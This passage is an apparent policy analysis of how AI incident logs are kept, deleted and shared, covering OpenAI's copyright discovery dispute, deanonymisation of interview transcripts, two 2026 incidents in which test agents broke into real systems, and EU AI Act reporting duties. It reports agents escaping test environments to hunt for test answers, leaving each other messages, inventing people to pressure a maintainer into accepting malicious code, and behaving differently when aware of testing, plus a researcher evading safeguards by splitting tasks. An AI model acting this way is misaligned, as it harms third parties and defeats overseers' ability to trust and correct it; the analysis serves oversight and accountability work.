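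In July the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their work. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, adds that an OpenAI engineer allegedly testified in April about a collection of roughly 78 million de-identified chats that the company assembled before the Times sued. If the news organisations' allegations are true, OpenAI already had much of what they wanted while it was telling the court how burdensome 20 million chats would be. A safety investigator should therefore ask what de-identified collections a provider already has before accepting that a new one would take months.

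### Whether someone could put the names back

OpenAI's brief cites a precedent from 2006, when AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names and two Times reporters identified one of them. The reporters did this by hand, but a language model with web access can now do much of the work.

Tianshi Li tested this on transcripts of interviews conducted by an AI system. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 such interviews with professionals about how they use AI, including 125 with scientists, without their names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li examined 24 of the scientists' interviews using widely available models that could search the web. The models linked six of them to specific scientific publications and therefore to their authors, in some cases identifying the interviewee uniquely. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the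 task into steps that looked harmless.

One in four is probably too high for ordinary ChatGPT users. Scientists talk about projects that they later publish, while most people don't publish anything about their debts and illnesses. But even a small success rate would expose many people in a collection of 20 million chats. Software that removes every clue would also be hard to write, because the details that identify a person may also be needed to understand what the model did.

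De-identified logs given to investigators therefore still need restrictions on their use. A secure room without internet access would prevent the method Li used, and a contract could forbid attempts to identify users. A European institute would probably also need a lawful transfer route to share the logs abroad, since the GDPR still covers logs whose content can identify someone.

### Deleting logs before anyone knows they matter

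OpenAI continued deleting chats after Wang denied the first preservation request in January, so her later order could save only those that still existed on 13 May 2025.

The same problem is worse for safety incidents, because people may discover them late. Suppose an AI agent corrupts a hospital's backups on 1 March and nobody notices until 10 April. If the provider keeps API logs for 30 days, it would erase the record on 31 March, so an order on 11 April would come too late to preserve it.

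Keeping all logs for longer would help investigators, but it would also leave more private material for thieves and litigants to obtain. *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, a Bloomberg Law article, quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, as saying that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data in the first place. He added that companies should not keep data longer than they need it. But a company does not know how long it will need a log of an accident it hasn't discovered. Longer retention would be easier to justify for agents that can do serious damage than for every chat, although such agents may also read other people's emails and files.

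### Chats the provider cannot read

Meta took the opposite approach on 13 May 2026, when it announced Incognito Chat, a mode in WhatsApp for talking to its Meta AI assistant. As Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* explains, the conversation takes place in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware, so that Meta cannot read it. Automated moderation still runs there. The design also limits what Meta can use for training and what the assistant can remember.

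The argument for making conversations unreadable to Meta is that users no longer have to rely on a company's promise. OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order stopped it from doing so for months. If Meta cannot read a conversation, its staff cannot leak it and a judge cannot usefully order Meta to produce the text.

Christakis, who had proposed such a design, acknowledges the main objection to it, that a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. Software inside the sealed environment might refuse to help a user plan a shooting, but no employee could read the messages and call the police. After a malfunction, engineers would have to rely on whatever the user could show them. The objection is strong, although Tumbler Ridge showed that being able to read conversations is not enough to prevent harm.

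OpenAI described a compromise in November 2025. It plans to encrypt chats so that even its own staff normally cannot read them, while automated systems look for serious dangers such as threats to someone's life. A small team of reviewers might see the chats these systems flag. Like Anthropic's retention periods, this would make misuse easier to investigate than malfunction. If OpenAI can open some chats for its reviewers, a court might order it to open others.

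### What a safety investigation could copy

A provider and an AI safety institute could adopt several of these arrangements by contract. The provider could put logs from the period of an incident in a separate store that few people can open. It could run the investigators' searches itself and let outside experts read the relevant chats in a secure room. OpenAI has already taken a similar approach in research, using software to analyse a million de-identified messages that no researcher was allowed to read.

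A random sample would help an institute estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice. It would be little use for investigating a single accident, because it would almost certainly miss the relevant chat. Investigators would need that particular log and probably the account it came from.

The news organisations needed court orders for the rest. Wang made OpenAI suspend its deletion policy, hand over chats it wanted to withhold and redo its redactions. An institute that depends on a provider's consent could ask for the same things, but would have to accept a refusal. Even with court orders, the news organisations were still waiting for a usable sample in January 2026, 20 months after they first asked for logs.

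## Two incidents with AI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, during tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents attacked other organisations' computer systems without being told to. The logs recorded models working on test exercises and contained little about ordinary users, so there was much less for the Stored Communications Act (SCA) and the GDPR's transfer rules to protect than in Tumbler Ridge or the New York Times case. But anyone who wanted to know what the agents had done still depended on whoever held the logs.

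### How OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they had the same incident

Hugging Face, a US company with French founders and an office in Paris, runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its security team stopped the intrusion several days before anyone knew where it came from.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 | Agents act on Hugging Face's systems until its security team cuts their network access |
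| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it does not know which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research network |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and the companies compare findings |
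| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The dates of the intrusion come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and most other dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. When OpenAI called on 17 July, it thought it might itself be a victim. By then, Hugging Face had closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

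Three details linked the two investigations on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. It had also come across the address of an OpenAI server and an account the agents had been using to store files on another company's platform. Security staff call such details indicators and exchange them routinely, because even a short one can show that two victims have the same attacker. Neither company had to share its logs with the other to establish the link.

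### What each company's logs could show

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events on its own machines, which it could use to work out the order of events and which credentials the intruder had touched. But it could not tell from the log what the agents were trying to achieve, and it did not know whether they ran on a commercial model or on one that anyone could download.

OpenAI had the rest of the record, including the models' reasoning, the test tasks and the messages the agents left for one another. Those logs showed that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had guessed that Hugging Face might store them. The logs also revealed victims that Hugging Face could not have identified. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

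OpenAI contributed to the timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The companies have not made public how many of the agents' transcripts OpenAI showed Hugging Face, or how much of its own log Hugging Face gave OpenAI in return. The only details we know they exchanged are indicators, and the detailed accounts that followed were written summaries.

Hugging Face's first difficulty was that it did not know which company to ask. For a week after the intrusion ended, nobody outside OpenAI could have identified that company with confidence. OpenAI could have made the connection sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving each other messages in May, and on 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity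 to the same kind of test but decided not to stop it. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Even a perfect treaty would not have helped a foreign investigator at that stage, because OpenAI's own responders had not connected the evidence.

Hugging Face then had trouble analysing the log it already held. It tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. This also kept the log, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models.

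### Who else could see OpenAI's records

OpenAI chose the outsiders who examined its records. They included the security company CrowdStrike and two American research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which studied how the models had behaved. OpenAI agreed that METR and Redwood would publish their findings and the terms of their engagement.

Everyone else had to wait for details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre, asking OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. When the Hugging Face timeline came out, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was under significant pressure to publish its own account. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 36 days after admitting its models' role. In it, the company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered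 a faster response.

Police could have done more than the critics, at least in the United States. OpenAI's test logs are its own business records rather than its users' messages, so a grand jury could probably have subpoenaed them. But a prosecutor would first need to suspect a crime, and apparently nobody had intended the break-in. Hugging Face did not say which police agencies it had informed, and neither company mentioned a European authority in its July statements. If the agents had read Europeans' personal data, the GDPR might have required Hugging Face to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. The company was still checking whether customers' data was affected when it announced the incident.

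### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run of the test and isolated the machines. They found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented people to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

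AISI's *Incident Report* came out a week later, on 4 August. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, it found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the tests ran without the companies' usual filters against hacking.

AISI had run the agents in its own research environment, so a British government body held the activity logs and an American company wanted to study them, the reverse of the usual situation. On the day of AISI's report, Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Because Anthropic ran the model, it may have kept some of the traffic, but whether it did is not public.

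According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's second report, the two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts and a larger group could read versions without the sensitive information. AISI was also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. So complete logs crossed the Atlantic, or at least Anthropic's staff could read them, without involving a court or relying on a treaty. AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October, 87 days after the incident.

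The transcripts contained some personal data, such as the names of the maintainer and other people on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. British data protection law restricts sending those names to the United States, but there is no public sign that this delayed the investigation. AISI replaced people's names and the test network's code name with placeholders in the excerpts it published. The code name is not personal data, but publishing it could help future models recognise the test and behave differently.

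### What AISI did with the transcripts

AISI had access to the model as well as the log, so it could also run tests on the model. During a long task, an agent periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model resume from there for up to 50 turns while another program imitated the internet, so nothing the model did could reach anyone. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person.

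After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. These results matter to anyone investigating an agent because the model's answers to questions after the event were a poor guide to what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. An investigator with only its written reasoning might have concluded it had made an honest mistake.

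On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during its own tests. It described them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After studying the transcripts in more depth, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and found that the models' reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. An outside body that had received only the July summary would have had a mistaken account, written in good faith but in a hurry.

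### Where the two October reports differ

The reports agree on the main facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. This is consistent with AISI's count of ten, which includes one run by GPT-5.6 Sol. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

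Anthropic examined one transcript closely and then the other eight. AISI concentrated on the attempted attack on the open-source project and repeated its experiments on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. A government institute that tests several companies' models is well placed to make this comparison, which a single company would struggle to make without its rivals' consent.

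Anthropic disagrees with Järviniemi and colleagues about why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarises the two possible explanations as improved training and models realising that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness of testing explains part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, which more often wrote that it might be in a test of its behaviour and then usually held back. Anthropic favoured improved training in its study of its own incidents, and had some evidence for it, since adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation.

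The incident transcripts are not enough to settle this. Järviniemi and colleagues write, about a related question, that an answer would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic was able to search its training data back to the Claude 4 models for the origin of the biased reasoning, but found no single cause. AISI had the model, its unabridged reasoning and the complete log of the incident, but its report does not use any of Anthropic's training records. Trade secrecy is the most likely reason, though AISI does not say that it asked for those records.

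### Access that institutes have before anything goes wrong

AISI could investigate quickly because the companies had already made it a trusted tester. It could switch off their filters and read the models' full reasoning, which most customers cannot do.

Such arrangements are voluntary. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, but neither is legally binding. As publicly described, these agreements cover access to models and joint research. They do not oblige a company to hand over a customer's logs if one of its agents causes an accident, for example in a Manchester hospital.

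Voluntary arrangements guarantee AISI little, as it learned in September 2026. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. About two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic's researchers were working with AISI on the July transcripts during the same period, so a company can cooperate on a past incident while refusing access to a new model.

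AISI's own security may have contributed to the refusals. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the incident and could resume most testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A company could reasonably hesitate to lend an unprotected model to a tester whose last experiment had reached the public internet. Access either never stopped completely or soon resumed. AISI's October experiments include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with their hacking filters off, which almost certainly needed the companies' help.

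The institutes also cooperate with each other. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share information and test models jointly. An international network of institutes, founded that November with ten members including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, has run several joint tests. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, the institutes ran the same tasks in different languages and compared the agents' logs. They can share those logs easily because they produced them. The network has no public procedure for passing on logs that a company lent to one member, and companies would probably stop lending logs to an institute that passed them on without permission.

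### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Private evaluators have lately obtained better terms than governments. The changes over a few months of 2026 were considerable.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can withhold from publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | Anything; Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing |
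| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions; no veto |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced in November | Whatever the agreed scope of each assessment covers | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

The first set of terms comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter their conclusions, and they expected different terms in future. Anthropic set out the new terms in its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, which compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, since a bank cannot end an examiner's access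 or redact the examiner's findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

METR also got broad terms for investigating the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests. The agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks, lets METR read transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

That investigation was useful even before METR published anything. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling material for METR in August, its staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and in these they found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as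 serious. Anthropic could still find the January incident seven months later only because it had kept the logs of its own tests. If it had applied its usual retention period for business customers' API traffic, it would have deleted them in February or March unless a detector had flagged them.

Even a right to make only narrow redactions can let a company withhold important evidence. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's staff had seen that evidence, so their conclusions are more reliable than an outsider's guess. But readers, including foreign governments, have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

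As far as their published descriptions show, none of these agreements provides for a foreign regulator or safety institute to receive the underlying records. OpenAI's list does include Apollo Research, which began in London, so a national border evidently doesn't prevent access when the company wants an evaluator to have it.

### What AI companies tell each other about misuse

AI companies mostly exchange conclusions and indicators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could use such an agreement to warn each other that a banned user was trying the same method elsewhere. The agreement is not public, and the Forum's description of it does not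 suggest that members routinely share users' conversations. Neither Hugging Face nor the Chinese developers were members.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which, it concluded, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them, and had informed victims and the authorities. Its 13-page public report explained how the operation was organised and how much of the work Claude had done, but included neither logs nor the usual indicators, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files. Several security researchers complained that without these they could not check Anthropic's account or look for the same attackers on their own networks.

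Their complaint about indicators was strong, because such details are easy to publish and rarely identify an innocent person. But Anthropic may have given some to the victims and authorities privately, and some attackers change addresses so often that a list soon becomes useless. Anthropic had a better case for withholding the conversations themselves, which would have contained information stolen from the victims and might have shown other attackers how to do the same.

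Rivals can cooperate more closely when no user is involved. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results. Each company gave the other access to a model, and the tester produced its own logs. This approach avoids most of the difficulties of sharing records, but it only works for behaviour that a tester can reproduce.

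### Trade secrecy, security, liability and competition law

Of the possible obstacles to sharing agents' logs, trade secrecy has the most direct evidence. Anthropic explicitly told METR that it was redacting material because competitors could use it. A long activity log can also reveal how a company instructs its agents, which tools it gives them and what an unreleased model can do. OpenAI's share of the Hugging Face logs came mainly from a research model that it never intended to release. Confidentiality agreements address much of this concern, as the terms between AISI and Anthropic show, but they depend on the company trusting the recipient. Change logs and training records are harder to share than transcripts because they are closer to what the company sells.

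Security is a sound reason to share logs carefully, but a weaker reason to withhold them entirely. The Hugging Face logs contained working credentials and attack commands, which criminals could have stolen from a badly protected office abroad. Companies can replace stolen credentials within days, making that part of the log harmless, and researchers can read the rest in a restricted environment. Anthropic has also published the transcript of Mythos 5's most serious break-in from the company's own tests, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. If a company can release such a log to everyone, it can probably show the log of a similar incident to a foreign safety institute.

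Fear of being sued is harder to document, since companies seldom give it as a reason. OpenAI wrote that its outside lawyers had retained CrowdStrike and other experts to assist them. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers in the hope that legal privilege will keep the findings from future opponents in court. But in 2020 a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had been involved in commissioning it. The judge ruled against the bank partly because it had shared the report with dozens of employees, its accountant and four regulators. Because of that case, a lawyer may advise against sending an incident report to a safety institute, whether at home or abroad. However, privilege protects advice and analysis much better than it protects the logs themselves, which a court can usually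 order a company to produce anyway. OpenAI also published an account of its own missed warnings, even though it would be useful to a plaintiff.

Competition law seems to have played little part in either incident. US authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because they are very different from exchanging prices or business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share threat indicators, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing, if they first remove unrelated personal information. But its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods. The exemption also fits indicators better than the full transcript of an agent's reasoning, and rivals who used an incident to agree on release dates could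 still face antitrust liability.

The 2015 Act protects companies when they share indicators with other companies, including competitors, or with the US government, but not when they share them with foreign governments. An American company that sends indicators to AISI, a part of the British government, therefore has to rely on a contract or on its own judgement of the risk.

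## Incident reports and log access under the EU AI Act

After the July 2026 incidents, outsiders saw the agents' logs only if the organisation holding them agreed. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives European authorities the right to demand some logs and requires companies to report serious incidents. It covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on logs until at least December 2027.

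### What the Act requires for high-risk systems

The Act's rules on logs apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that ranks job applicants, assesses credit or prioritises emergency calls, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk, so these rules would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge conversations.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains four main duties on logs:

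- A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12).
- The provider and the deployer, which is the organisation using the system, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period (Articles 19 and 26).
- The provider must give an authority access to those logs if the authority makes a reasoned request (Article 21).
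- A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who must also supply the logs on request (Article 22).

The Act's six-month retention period is about six times as long as OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep business customers' API logs. The duty to keep logs also applies to a customer that holds them itself, so a contract under which nobody keeps them would be hard to reconcile with the Act.

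The Act is much vaguer about what a log must contain. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Other providers must record events "relevant for" spotting risks and monitoring the system, and they largely decide which events those are. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act prescribes no fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or delegated tasks. They add that keeping logs for six months may not be enough if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. A provider might therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to show investigators the web page that misled its agent.

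The provider must keep technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, so it could still help an investigator when the logs are no longer available.

A separate duty, in Article 73, is to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as malfunctions or other incidents that directly or indirectly lead to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
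- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report once it has established that its system probably caused the incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it must do so no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider can meet these deadlines with an incomplete report and send the rest later.

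The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This helps preserve the faulty version of the system, but Article 73 does not expressly require the provider to preserve the logs.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the AI Act's timetable a few days before most of the Act took effect.

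| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Incident reports on the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, but with little or no practical effect yet |
| Logging, log retention and access to logs for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same log duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

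Pustozerova and colleagues write that Article 73 has applied since August. The Omnibus did not change that start date, but it postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A provider can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so it has nothing to report until then. A regulator could reply that the EU would have postponed Article 73 as well if it had wanted to delay reporting. The provider probably has the better argument, because a duty on high-risk systems is hard to apply without the rule that defines them.

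Many older systems will remain exempt after the new dates. The Act generally applies to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus made the European Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms. The Office can already order those companies to retain data, explain their systems and give it access to them.

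These powers can be used only to enforce duties already in force. One such duty is the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies if the provider intends that use or lacks adequate safeguards. If Grok made such images on X now, the AI Office could order X to keep the relevant records. The Office could not yet fine a company for failing to log what an AI recruitment agent did, because that logging duty is not yet in force.

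### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the article's requirement that providers track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, providers must also report them to national authorities.

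The Act does not specify how many days that allows, but a voluntary code of practice does. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on incidents, and Meta declined to sign. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 but can propose another way to do so.

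Commitment 9 of the code gives a signatory the following time to send its first report after learning that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's control;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

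The signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years.

It is unclear whether these rules covered the July 2026 incidents. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release its main research model in the Hugging Face case. That case showed that a model can cause harm before it goes on the market, so the exclusion is a serious weakness if the aim is to learn from accidents.

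The AI Office can demand documents and other information from these model providers, and can run its own tests on a model if the documents are not enough. The "additional information" it can demand to assess compliance could well include chat logs, though the Act does not specifically mention them here. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines on providers that refuse, of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

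### Whether a report must contain logs

Neither Article 73 nor the code requires a company to attach the log. An incident report is a description.

The code asks for a fairly detailed incident report that includes the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and a root cause analysis. That analysis should describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed. The Commission's November 2025 template has matching fields, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A company could quote a few lines of the log in its report and withhold the rest.

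In September 2025, the Commission issued a draft incident report template for high-risk systems. It has five sections, including one on the system and one on the incident, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. No final version appears to have been published.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first purpose of these reports. A description of the incident is enough for that, since an authority that receives three similar reports can see a pattern without reading any transcripts. But a description is a poor basis for establishing the cause, as Anthropic found when it had to correct its first account of its July incidents. An authority that wants to check a company's explanation has to request the log separately.

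### An emergency-call agent in Spain and Poland

Suppose a San Francisco company sells an agent that answers emergency calls and decides which are urgent. It built the agent on its own general-purpose model and has a representative in Dublin. The agent went on the market in January 2028, so the postponed duties apply. On 1 March a man in Spain dies after the agent gives his heart attack low priority. The same fault leaves a woman in Poland seriously injured.

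1. The Spanish and Polish emergency services, as deployers, must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and their own national authorities.
2. The provider reports to the AI Office, because it made both the agent and the model. The limit is 11 March for the death and 16 March for the injury, if the emergency services learned of both on 1 March. A cautious provider would report by 3 March in case the fault counts as a widespread infringement.
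3. The AI Office passes the relevant information to the authority in Ireland, where the representative is. The Act does not expressly require it to send the report to Spain or Poland, though those authorities should already have heard from the emergency services.
4. The provider investigates the fault and corrects it.
5. The AI Office asks the provider or its Dublin representative for the logs. It can make a simple request, which the company may decline, or adopt a binding decision.

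Spain's authority still supervises the Spanish emergency service and can seek any logs the service holds. To get the provider's copy, it would normally have to go through the AI Office. If it has good reason to suspect that the provider broke the Act, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The AI Office might therefore not answer a request made on 1 April until 1 August, one month before the provider could delete the log of the fatal call. The AI Office would be wise to order the provider to keep the log at the start.

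If the provider refuses to comply with a binding decision, the AI Office can fine it up to the same maximum as a model provider and add a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that daily penalty would be up to about €2.7 million. The AI Office can also inspect business premises in the EU and order the agent off the market, but it has no power to search the company's headquarters in San Francisco. The representative must resign if it believes the provider is breaking its obligations, and the provider could not lawfully keep selling the agent without appointing a new representative.

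The emergency service is the provider's customer, so it could consent to the disclosure of callers' words to a foreign government or supply its own copy. The provider would therefore have a weak excuse here if it refused on the grounds that the US Stored Communications Act forbids the disclosure.

If a Spanish start-up had built the agent on the American company's model, the start-up would be the provider and would report to the authorities in both Spain and Poland. It would need a contract with the American company that gave it enough information and technical access to comply with the Act. If the contract did not cover the model's reasoning, the start-up might be unable to hand it over.

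If the same accident happened in December 2026, the logging rules would not help. The American company would have to report the accident to the AI Office under Article 55 if its model posed systemic risk, but it might already have deleted the log under its ordinary retention policy.

### What EU authorities may pass to other countries

Suppose a British regulator then wants to know whether the agent is safe for British callers. Article 78 obliges EU authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act. The Commission and member states may still share such information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate protection (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78*).

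No arrangement for this purpose has been made public. The AI Office agreed to cooperate with Singapore's AI safety institute in November 2024, but the published descriptions cover joint testing and general information exchange, not access to companies' confidential logs.

Medicines regulators have shown that such arrangements can work but can take many years. The EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have had confidentiality arrangements since 2003, but they did not agree until 2017 on terms that let the FDA send complete inspection reports, including trade secrets, to its European counterparts.

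Even with an arrangement, the UK AI Security Institute might not qualify, because it tests models and does not regulate anyone. The Act also restricts information the AI Office collects under its new powers, which "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". A foreign regulator would want the log to enforce its own law, and a provider could argue that this is a different purpose. Even within the Commission, according to a recital of the Omnibus, officials may use information from an AI Act case in a Digital Services Act case, such as the one about Grok, only if the company agrees.

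If the log contains personal data, the authority also needs a lawful transfer route under the GDPR or, for the AI Office, under a similar regulation for EU institutions. The adequacy decision for Britain would cover a transfer to a British regulator, but a transfer to a US agency would probably need an arrangement between public bodies.

Authorities can avoid most of these difficulties if they share only a warning. Without sharing any call records, the AI Office could tell its British counterpart that the agent misjudges heart attacks. That might be enough to prevent another death, though British engineers would still have to trust someone else's explanation of the fault.

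### California and New York

Most of the leading American developers are also subject to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of the most powerful models.

| Rules | What the company reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or other serious harm, and breaches of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities or the AI Office |
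| EU code of practice | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The AI Office |
| California | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency |
| New York | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

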